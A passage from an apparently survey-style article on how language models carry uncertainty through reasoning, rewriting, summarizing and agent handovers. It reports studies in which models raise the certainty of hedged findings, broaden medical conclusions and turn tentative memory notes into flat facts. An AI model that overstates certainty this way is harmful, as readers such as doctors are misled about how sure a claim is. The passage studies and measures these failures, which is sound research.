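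BLInD and QUITE avoid missing information by giving a probability for every case, which ordinary reports rarely do. Some systems have the language model fill in what the text leaves out. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes one built on Llama 3.1 70B. The model analyzes a short story, works out which factors depend on which, and writes a program in the language WebPPL. A separate algorithm then samples from the program to answer questions about the story. The calculation can be inspected, but the program can contain assumptions that the story's author never made.

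A user may not notice a bad assumption in a single formal model. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) therefore has a language model write many formal models of the same problem and takes a weighted average of their answers. If half of them treat two doubts as independent and the other half give them a common cause, the average reflects that disagreement. Averaging can't correct an error that nearly all of the formal models share, such as reading "possible" as 50%.

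Researchers can also use the programs to train models. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on data that such programs generate. A model trained this way can answer without running a solver, but its user no longer gets an explicit calculation and has to trust that the training carries over to new problems.

### Averaging over the claims that came before

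Another remedy leaves the chain of thought in prose and gives each step a score. This is the approach of ARES, the method by You and colleagues that keeps or drops earlier claims at random and averages the support for the next one. The score of step k is

τₖ = Σ Pr(α) × E(C(α), Cₖ)

Here α is one combination of kept and dropped earlier claims, and Pr(α) is its probability. C(α) is the set of kept claims, and Cₖ is the claim made in step k. E is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the kept claims support Cₖ, as estimated by a language model that serves as the entailment judge. The sum runs over all combinations.

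Suppose a chain starts with the claim that a patient has pneumonia, which has a probability of 0.7. The second claim is that the patient needs an X-ray. The judge rates its support at 0.9 if the pneumonia claim is kept and at 0.1 otherwise. The last claim, that the patient needs an appointment in the radiology department, is certain if the patient needs an X-ray and has no support otherwise.

| Pneumonia | X-ray | Probability of the combination | Support for the appointment |
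|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 1 |
| kept | dropped | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0 |
| dropped | kept | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 1 |
| dropped | dropped | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0 |

The appointment scores 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, the same as the X-ray. A judge that assumes every earlier sentence is true would give it a 1, because the last step by itself contains no error. The number of combinations doubles with each additional claim, so ARES samples them instead of listing them all.

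You and colleagues tested how well the scores reveal errors. For an artificial dataset called ClaimTrees, they wrote chains that apply simple rules and then removed one of the rules, so that the step relying on it no longer had any support. In one chain, the missing rule leads from AZ to SG:

| Step | ARES score | Score from a judge that accepts all earlier steps | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
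| Derive H3 from VD | 0.79 | 1 | sound |
| Derive AZ from H3 | 0.82 | 1 | sound |
| Derive SG from AZ | 0 | 0 | unsound |
| Derive C6 from SG | 0 | 1 | unsound |

The rule in the last row exists, but nobody has established SG. Of the eight methods compared, only ARES judged all the steps correctly. On chains of up to 50 steps, its macro-F1 stayed at 89% or higher, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives sound and unsound steps equal weight.

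These results depend on the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the overall score on ClaimTrees fell from 90% to 72%. On DeltaBench, a benchmark of long reasoning chains, it fell from 71% to 50%, below the 58% scored by a simpler method that compared each step only with the starting claims.

The scores are also better at separating good steps from bad ones than at measuring certainty. Both sound steps in the example follow strictly from the rules, so a perfect judge would give them a 1 instead of about 0.8. To decide which scores count as errors, You and colleagues chose a threshold using examples with known answers. When they varied the probability of the starting claims on ClaimTrees, treating all of them as certain worked best. The experiments show that ARES can detect mistakes in a chain, but they don't test whether it correctly carries a premise's hedge through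 to the conclusion.

To apply ARES to hedged text, a user would have to replace each hedge with a starting probability. "The patient probably has pneumonia" would become "the patient has pneumonia", with a probability of perhaps 0.7. If the hedge also stayed in the sentence, the method could count the same doubt twice.

### A chain of thought as a probabilistic program

Richardson, Feng and colleagues, in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, turn the chain of thought itself into a program, in a language they call Copper. Each step becomes a variable that is true with some probability, and the program returns an answer only if all the steps that the answer depends on are true. In their example, a model considers whether the members of the band The Police could perform lawful arrests:

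| Step | Likelihood of the text | Confidence the model states |
|---|---|---|
| The members of The Police were musicians | 0.86 | 0.7 |
| Only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| So the answer is no | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| All three steps (product) | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Copper accepts either set, so its user has to decide what the numbers mean. The likelihoods come from token probabilities and measure how predictable the text was. The sentence about law enforcement officers has the highest likelihood of the three, although it is false wherever the law allows citizen's arrests.

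Multiplying likelihoods also favors short chains. Richardson and colleagues give the example of whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car. The model gave three steps for "no", with likelihoods of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and two for "yes", with 0.921 and 0.92. The average is slightly higher for "no", but the product is higher for "yes" (0.85, compared with 0.79 for "no") because its chain is one step shorter.

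To fix this, Copper can average the steps' probabilities instead of multiplying them. One way is to convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), take the mean and convert it back. In the kayak example this gives about 0.96 for "no" and 0.92 for "yes". Averaging makes sense for likelihoods, since a chain isn't less reliable just because it contains more text. But it is wrong when the conclusion needs several independent premises to all be true, such as those about the ten vaccine depots, because their probabilities have to be multiplied. Xia and colleagues list the lack of formal foundations for combining signals of uncertainty as one of five open research problems.

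Copper can also calculate how strongly an answer depends on each number. In the example about The Police, the probability of "no" is most sensitive to the last step, which had the lowest likelihood. Richardson and colleagues use this to estimate how much the numbers would have to change to produce a different answer. A large margin is reassuring if the numbers are uncertain, but it doesn't protect against a false premise that the model rates as nearly certain. Their case studies were still under way when they described the language, and they gave no benchmark scores, so it is too early to say whether Copper makes answers more accurate.

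## Whether certainty survives rewriting

A paraphrase adds no evidence and draws no conclusions, so each claim in it should be exactly as certain as in the original. This makes a rewrite easier to judge than an inference from hedged premises, where someone has to work out how much certainty should remain. The loss of "possibly" from the COPD report, for example, was a copying error.

Belem and colleagues measured how often models make such errors. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in a rewrite is

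δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A model's certainty distortion is the share of its rewrites for which δ is not zero. Increases and decreases count equally, whatever their size.

### Comparing two texts

Older classifiers score one text at a time and miss many increases. One of them gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4-mini compare the original and the rewrite directly:

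1. The judge sees the texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is the original.
2. It writes out its reasoning about the signs of certainty in each text and chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".
3. It does the same again with the texts in the opposite order.
4. If both answers favor the same text, the milder answer counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

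To check the judge, 129 people compared texts from a set of 240 pairs. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's α of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is thus at least as good as one annotator, which is a modest standard when annotators disagree so much.

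A test on deliberately edited sentences is a better measure of the judge's errors. Using an earlier prompt that offered three answers, the judge detected 99 of 100 reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. But it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, and nine of those reported changes were increases. Some of those pairs may have differed, since the researchers who checked a sample often disagreed about them too. Even so, distortion rates not far above 13% are hard to distinguish from errors by the judge.

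### What one rewrite changes

Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which Belem and colleagues had selected for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased each finding and also rewrote it as a New York Times journalist might. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also simplified it for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed:

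| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

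Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "we show" to "our analysis proves". In another, Claude wrote that something heavily influences antibiotic prescribing, where the original said only that it "appears to be" a factor. But GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

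A hedged sentence has more room to become certain than a confident one, so Belem and colleagues also compared equal-sized groups of the least and most certain findings. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. The extra room therefore doesn't fully explain why models raise certainty more often than they lower it.

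Larger models still often changed the certainty of findings when rewriting them as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 55.7% of findings and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 69.5%, both lower rates than those of smaller models in the same families. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano, but mostly in the opposite direction. It raised certainty in 15.1% of findings and so lowered it in 31%.

When models rewrote or summarized whole abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences did. These figures are more tentative because the judge first had to match claims between the two documents, and nobody has compared its results with human judgments.

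### How serious the changes are

Most of the changes were slight. If only the answers "Clearly A" and "Clearly B" count, distortion in news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4–16%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A clear change in one rewrite out of ten would matter a great deal in a hospital, but it is far less distortion than "up to 75%".

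A language model that judges other models may also rate its own family too favorably. When Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with one of the older classifiers, they found distortion in 29% to 42% of the news rewrites and 3% to 13% of the X-ray rewrites. GPT-5.4-nano again had the lowest rate of the five models in news rewriting, so its good result there probably isn't due to this bias. The classifier found that Llama 3.3 raised the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it lowered it, while the analysis using GPT-5.4-mini found the reverse. The evidence for a general tendency toward greater certainty is therefore stronger than the evidence for the direction of change in any one model.

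Length explains part of the tendency, since hedges take up words and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But among news rewrites that differed from the original by at most one word, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of cases. A model can do this without cutting any words, for example by replacing "suggests" with "shows".

### Comparison with journalists

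Belem and colleagues cite studies which suggest that people also exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings in press releases, news and social media, for example by making them sound more certain. Models may have learned to do the same from such texts. GPT-5.4-mini compared the same 397 findings with real news reports about them and found a change in certainty in 23.9%, roughly half the rate of the best of the five models.

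The comparison is suggestive at most. Nobody had asked the journalists to preserve a particular sentence's meaning, and they may have known more about the research. Belem and colleagues also used only findings whose news version people had rated as a close match, which may have excluded some of the worst exaggerations and made the journalists look better.

### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also overstate a finding by making it broader. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for three changes: dropping a quantity or a reference to particular participants, moving from the past to the present tense, and turning a result into a recommendation. One trial had found a diabetes drug better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, some of whom were taking other medication.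 Llama 3.3's summary called the drug effective and safe for youths with type 2 diabetes.

On medical abstracts, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 than in the originals. For Claude models the difference was between −1 and 20 points. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model and expert summaries of 100 medical articles, and found that the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The models are now old, and some of these changes are harmless, since the present tense is often justified. But many of the broad summaries still contained "may" or "suggests", so a program that checks only whether hedges survive would not detect their broader conclusions.

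Newer systems also overstate what their sources support. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for limits and counterevidence. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, and a score of 3 or more means that it is materially stronger or broader than the evidence. These are the results on one of the four sets of questions:

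| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Every system scored at least 22% in the middle column on all four sets. The standard is strict, because an agent asked to find limits will usually find some. But this strictness can't explain the large differences between systems. Gemini's reports were the longest and cited many more documents than those of the two GPT systems, which gave it more conflicting evidence to reconcile.

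Losing hedges doesn't always make a text more certain. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model summarize transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I feel that" fell from about 4.6 to 0.9 per 100 words, but words expressing certainty also became less common. A second model mistook 1 of 64 misleading videos for a sound one when it judged them from full transcripts, and 32 when it judged them from the summaries. The lost hedges may have contributed, but the summaries also removed much of the emotional and personal language.

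### Instructions and temperature

One obvious remedy is to tell the model to preserve certainty. Belem and colleagues added instructions to the prompts for scientific findings, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, the three instructions reduced average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. This corrects the average over many texts but does little for a doctor reading one report, since about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their originals in certainty.

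A vaguer instruction can do harm. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion almost doubled.

The evidence on temperature is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most probable token, increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making texts more certain. The studies used different models and tasks, and the first measured breadth while the second measured certainty. Lowering the temperature may therefore help keep a summary within the scope of its source without preserving the hedges.

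### Repeated rewriting

Small changes can add up when a model rewrites its own output. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a text five times in a row and compared every version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one pass and 40% after five. Decreases in certainty hardly became more common. One sentence went from "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to "may be present" and then to "are present". Comparing each version only with the previous one could easily miss the first of these changes.

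With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass. One possible reason, which Belem and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis, is that the X-ray sentences had more hedges to lose, about three times as many per 100 words. That difference is partly a result of how they chose the sentences.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, in which Gemini 3 Flash passed on the important parts of a message 100 times. In a news article about library renovations, the place name always survived, while hedges had a half-life of one step. The article contained only two hedges and shrank from 195 words to about 50, so this is weak evidence about hedges in general.

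Their second experiment is more informative. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". These started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps they were all close to 4.4. This fits the X-ray results if the hedged sentences there were also drifting toward a middle level. Such a drift is just as bad for reasoning as a general rise in certainty, because a premise that was almost certain ends up with the same hedge as one that was barely possible.

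### Handovers between agents

In many applications, one model's output becomes another's input with no human in between. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that this output is often a search query, a command or a filled-in form, with no place for a hedge. An agent that barely preferred one option therefore sends the same command as an agent that was sure. In their experiments, passing along a signal of uncertainty made the receiving model less overconfident for every model they tested.

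Agents also store notes for use in their own later steps. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that extract facts from conversations for later use. Both turned every tentative remark into a flat statement, whereas a store that kept the original words changed none. When given a note with the false statement "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. When the note described her as "probably" an admin, two models granted none and the others 24% to 40%. "Reportedly" gave much less protection, and most models treated it like a flat assertion. Labelling a flat note "unverified" was also unreliable. Kwon's scenarios are few and artificial, but they suggest that storing the speaker's own words is safer than adding a warning afterwards.

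An agent can express certainty in numbers instead of words. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and Globus-Harris, 2026), agents with different information about a maze did better when they exchanged probabilities for each move than when they exchanged only the moves they proposed, provided the probabilities were calibrated. But in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), forwarding an agent's numerical stance and confidence without its written reasons had only about a fifth of the full message's effect on later agents, while forwarding the reasons without the numbers had about two thirds.

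Models can relay a message through several handovers with little or no loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass twelve facts through six handovers, with instructions to pass on the complete message. A strong model preserved at least 97% of the facts in every format, and all of them when told to convey each fact and copy names and numbers exactly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved only 61% to 82%. Zeng did not test hedges, but a system could treat "possibly" as part of the fact and require models to copy it exactly. The hedge would have to be in the first message, since faithful copying also preserves earlier mistakes. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name remained at the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

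## Whether a model's hedges match its own confidence

A model that summarizes a report can copy the writer's hedges, but a model that answers from memory has to choose its own. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the model answers "probably in 1932". If the model is well calibrated and uses "probably" in its usual sense, about 70% of its answers with that word are right. We can also check whether the hedge is faithful to the model's own confidence. It is if the model gives 1932 a probability of about 70%, even if the bridge opened in 1934.

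A hedge can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A model that learned the wrong opening date in training may answer "1932" every time. "It certainly opened in 1932" is then faithful but false. If a model would answer "1934" almost as often as "1932", writing "1932" without a hedge is unfaithful, even if 1932 is right. Faithfulness is the easier standard to meet, because no model can pick out which of its firm beliefs are false and hedge only those.

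### Estimating confidence by asking again

Researchers who test faithfulness usually estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimate it as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers the same question 20 more times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
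3. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks whether each sentence of the first answer is consistent with each of the 20 new answers. It scores a consistent answer 0, an inconsistent one 1, and an unclear case 0.5.
4. The confidence in a sentence is one minus the average score.

If 14 answers agree with "1932", four contradict it and two are unclear, the confidence is 1 − (4 + 1)/20 = 0.75, because each unclear answer counts as half a contradiction. Gemini's verdicts matched those of human annotators 98% of the time.

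The method may give weakly hedged sentences too high a score, because Gemini is given the whole sentence, including its hedge. "It might be 1932" is arguably consistent with "it's probably 1934", whereas "it's 1932" is not. The annotators followed the same instruction, so this check could not reveal the problem. In one of Liu and Cohan's examples, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain that" a man was born in Belgrade, and the sentence received a confidence of 1.00, perhaps because all 20 answers expressed the same uncertainty.

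### The average confidence behind each hedge

Earlier studies compared models' confidence with what people understand by each hedge, and found a poor match. There is a more charitable possibility. A model might use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident, which would mislead people at first but would still be informative to anyone who learned its habits. Liu and Cohan tested this idea with 13 models and 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge their answers, with at most one hedge per sentence, and calculated the average confidence of all the sentences that contained each hedge. These are some of the results for Qwen3-32B:

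| Hedge | Obscure people and works (PopQA) | Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | Spotting hallucinations (HaluEval) | Science exams (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "presumably" | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| "apparently" | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

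The same word stood for very different degrees of confidence. "Possibly" in a science answer signaled higher confidence than "probably" in an answer about an obscure film. Some variation is normal. A careful speaker who uses "likely" for any confidence between 0.6 and 0.85 will average near 0.6 on hard questions and near 0.85 on easy ones. But Qwen's average for "likely" ranged from 0.57 to 0.96, which is too wide for a single grade of certainty.

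Liu and Cohan use several measures to summarize each model's behavior. The error is the typical gap between a hedge's average confidence and the confidence of new sentences that contain it, in the same dataset or a different one. The spread is the standard deviation of the hedges' averages within a dataset, divided by their mean. Rank consistency is 1 if the hedges rank in the same order in every dataset and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

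| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other dataset | Spread | Rank consistency | Rank consistency without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
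| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The small spreads mean the hedges' values lie close together. If the average is 0.8, a spread of 0.2 puts most hedges within about 0.16 of it. The models' confidence in individual sentences usually covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so there were plenty of differences for the hedges to reflect. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones used hedges more consistently across datasets but distinguished less between one hedge and another.

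The rank order is weaker evidence for the charitable idea than it looks. Most models score about 0.7 or more, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as if it were another hedge. When they removed the unhedged sentences, rank consistency fell for 11 of the 13 models. Much of the apparent order came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Even that difference isn't reliable. In GPT-5's answers to science questions, unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for those with "most likely".

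A model can have low rank consistency without using hedges at random, because tiny differences can reorder values that lie close together. For the six hedges in the first table, the rank correlation between the two sets of factual questions is about 0.09, yet "possibly" comes last in both, and the other five are within 0.05 of each other on SimpleQA. People treat "probably" and "likely" as near synonyms too, so we shouldn't expect a fixed order between them. But Qwen3-32B's confidence was higher with "probably" than with "possibly" in all 11 datasets. Liu and Cohan also find that larger models' values form several clusters within their narrow range. This evidence suggests that at least some models have a few coarse grades, whose values change with the subject.

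The instructions may have made the hedges less informative. Liu and Cohan's prompt asked for "only your hedged answer", which encourages a model to hedge even when it has no doubt. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, although its confidence was 1.00. The models also answered with reasoning switched off or at the lowest available setting, so the results describe their immediate choice of words.

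### How often hedged answers are right

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had earlier measured how often answers with each hedge were right, instead of how confident the model was. When GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, 31 answers contained "fairly certain" and 20 of those (64.5%) were right. They repeated this for all common hedges in seven models and seven datasets.

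The results resemble those for confidence. When the researchers used a hedge's accuracy on some questions to predict its accuracy on others from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8.2%. The error rose to 17.7% when they applied the values to a different dataset. The order of the hedges was also unstable, with an average rank consistency of 0.21. More accurate models had more stable hedges, but seven models are too few to be sure of this.

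When the models gave percentages instead of words, the calibration error was 16.6%. Hedges seem better calibrated than percentages within a dataset, but the comparison favors hedges. The researchers used questions with known answers to work out the probability each hedge stood for, but did not adjust the percentages.

Liu and colleagues also fault models for almost never having a hedge whose answers were correct less than 10% of the time. This seems too harsh because most of their questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 10% should answer "no", and the most likely of five options always has a probability of at least 20%. Very low accuracy would therefore be a sign that the model chose its answers poorly, not that it hedged honestly.

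Hedges can line up with accuracy when a system assigns them deliberately. In Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, a model answers questions using both a set of retrieved facts, which may be wrong, and its own knowledge. It reports the two separately, in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." The table shows how often the second part was right:

| Wording | Qwen3.5 35B, answers | Qwen3.5 35B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, answers | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy |
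|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

For both models, accuracy falls as the hedges express less confidence. But the hedges came from a small separate network, which estimated how reliable each piece of the model's knowledge was and supplied a matching phrase. Qwen also left out the hedge in 67% of its answers, and those answers were right less often than the ones marked "I am confident". A reader who takes an unhedged answer as the most certain kind will therefore trust it too much.

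Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied unprompted hedges. They gave five open models 142 factual questions and told them only to answer accurately and concisely. Each question also had a version that omitted its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", which a model can answer only by guessing which chief the user means.

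Of the wrong answers to both versions, 75.3% contained no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), and hedged answers were wrong more often (64%) than unhedged ones (40.2%). Still, the wording only weakly separated right from wrong answers. The probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounded less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half, was 0.56 (the AUROC), where 0.5 is chance.

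The models hedged only slightly more when they had to guess. When questions lacked necessary information, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers that were hedged rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it. In a third of cases, however, the models asked for clarification instead of answering, which also expresses uncertainty and is often more useful than a "probably".

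The figure of 75% somewhat overstates how often the models failed to hedge, because Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged hedging. The study can't show whether the models' hedges matched their confidence, because it collected one answer per question and had no token probabilities. Some of the unhedged errors may have been answers the model was confident in and would have repeated 20 times out of 20.

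### Hedges inside the chain of thought

A model that gives a plain answer may have written "maybe" or "wait, let me check" many times on the way to it. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, use such remarks to predict whether the answer is right. They count the hedges h in a chain of thought and the phrases v that announce a check, such as "verify" or "substitute back", and calculate

hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1)

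The ratio is the number of hedges in a chain divided by the number of checks plus 1. A chain with six hedges has a ratio of 2 if it contains two checks and 1 if it contains five. Checks lower the ratio because they may have resolved the doubt. Adding 1 avoids dividing by zero when a chain has no checks, and any chain without hedges has a ratio of 0.

Models differ in how they express doubt, so the method builds separate lists of phrases for each one. It starts from words that several language models associate with doubt or with checking. It then searches 90 of each model's reasoning chains for phrases with a similar meaning. This step doesn't require correct answers.

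Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on difficult multiple-choice questions. The chains without any hedges led to the right answer 96.1% of the time:

| Model | Share of chains without hedges | Accuracy of those chains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
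| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Gemini's result rests on only seven chains. For the other models, a lack of hedges in the reasoning is a far better sign of a correct answer than a lack of hedges in the final answer. Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 apparent errors among the unhedged chains and attributed all but eight to faulty or ambiguous questions, which would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. But reviewing only the apparent errors can only raise the accuracy, so 96.1% is the safer figure.

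Hedges in the reasoning are much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. The models were right about 80% of the time overall, which implies an accuracy of roughly 75% for chains that contained hedges. A program that rejected all of those chains would throw away far more right answers than wrong ones. It could instead combine the ratio with the percentage the model gives when asked how sure it is. This combination accepted 71% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right.

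Pandey and colleagues also compared the ratio with other predictors of error. Its average AUROC was 0.75, about the same as for the percentages the models gave and slightly higher than for semantic entropy (0.74), which measures how much the meaning of ten repeated answers varies. Hedges in one chain of thought can therefore predict errors about as well as sampling ten answers. Combining the ratio with the percentage raised the AUROC to 0.79, but combining the chain's length with the percentage gave 0.78, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Easy questions probably lead to short chains with few hedges, so the ratio may partly reflect how difficult the question is.

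The companies behind Claude, Grok and Gemini provide only summaries of the models' reasoning. On average, these summaries were twice as likely as full reasoning chains to contain no hedges. Summarizing may have removed some hedges, as it does in other texts. If so, the hedges a user sees may be a poor guide to how much the model hedged.

A simple count of hedges also ignores where in the reasoning they occur. A "maybe" in the first line, before a careful derivation, counts as much as one in the last line. The count can't show whether the model kept hedging after its answer was already settled. To find out, researchers could stop the chain of reasoning at different points, sample several answers from each, and see whether the answers converge when the hedges disappear.

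### Does longer reasoning help?

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei et al., 2025) found that reasoning models were typically overconfident and became more so as they reasoned longer, but *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao et al., 2025) found that reasoning improved GPT-5's hedging. The results may differ partly because the first study asked models to state their confidence as numbers, while the second examined confidence expressed in words.

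Both findings could also be true of the same model. Suppose that without reasoning a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has an average confidence of 70%. With reasoning, it gets 75 right and has an average confidence of 90%. Its overconfidence has grown from 10 to 15 percentage points. But if its remaining hedges now fall mostly on the 25 wrong answers, they have become more useful for deciding which answers to check.

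The overconfidence result covers more models, so it is the safer basis for a general expectation. The GPT-5 result shows that overconfidence isn't inevitable. Neither result settles whether reasoning makes hedges more faithful, because both studies compared expressed confidence with accuracy, not with the model's own confidence. If longer reasoning leads a model to the same wrong answer every time, the word "certainly" matches the model's confidence better, even though the answer is still wrong.

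### Training a model to hedge faithfully

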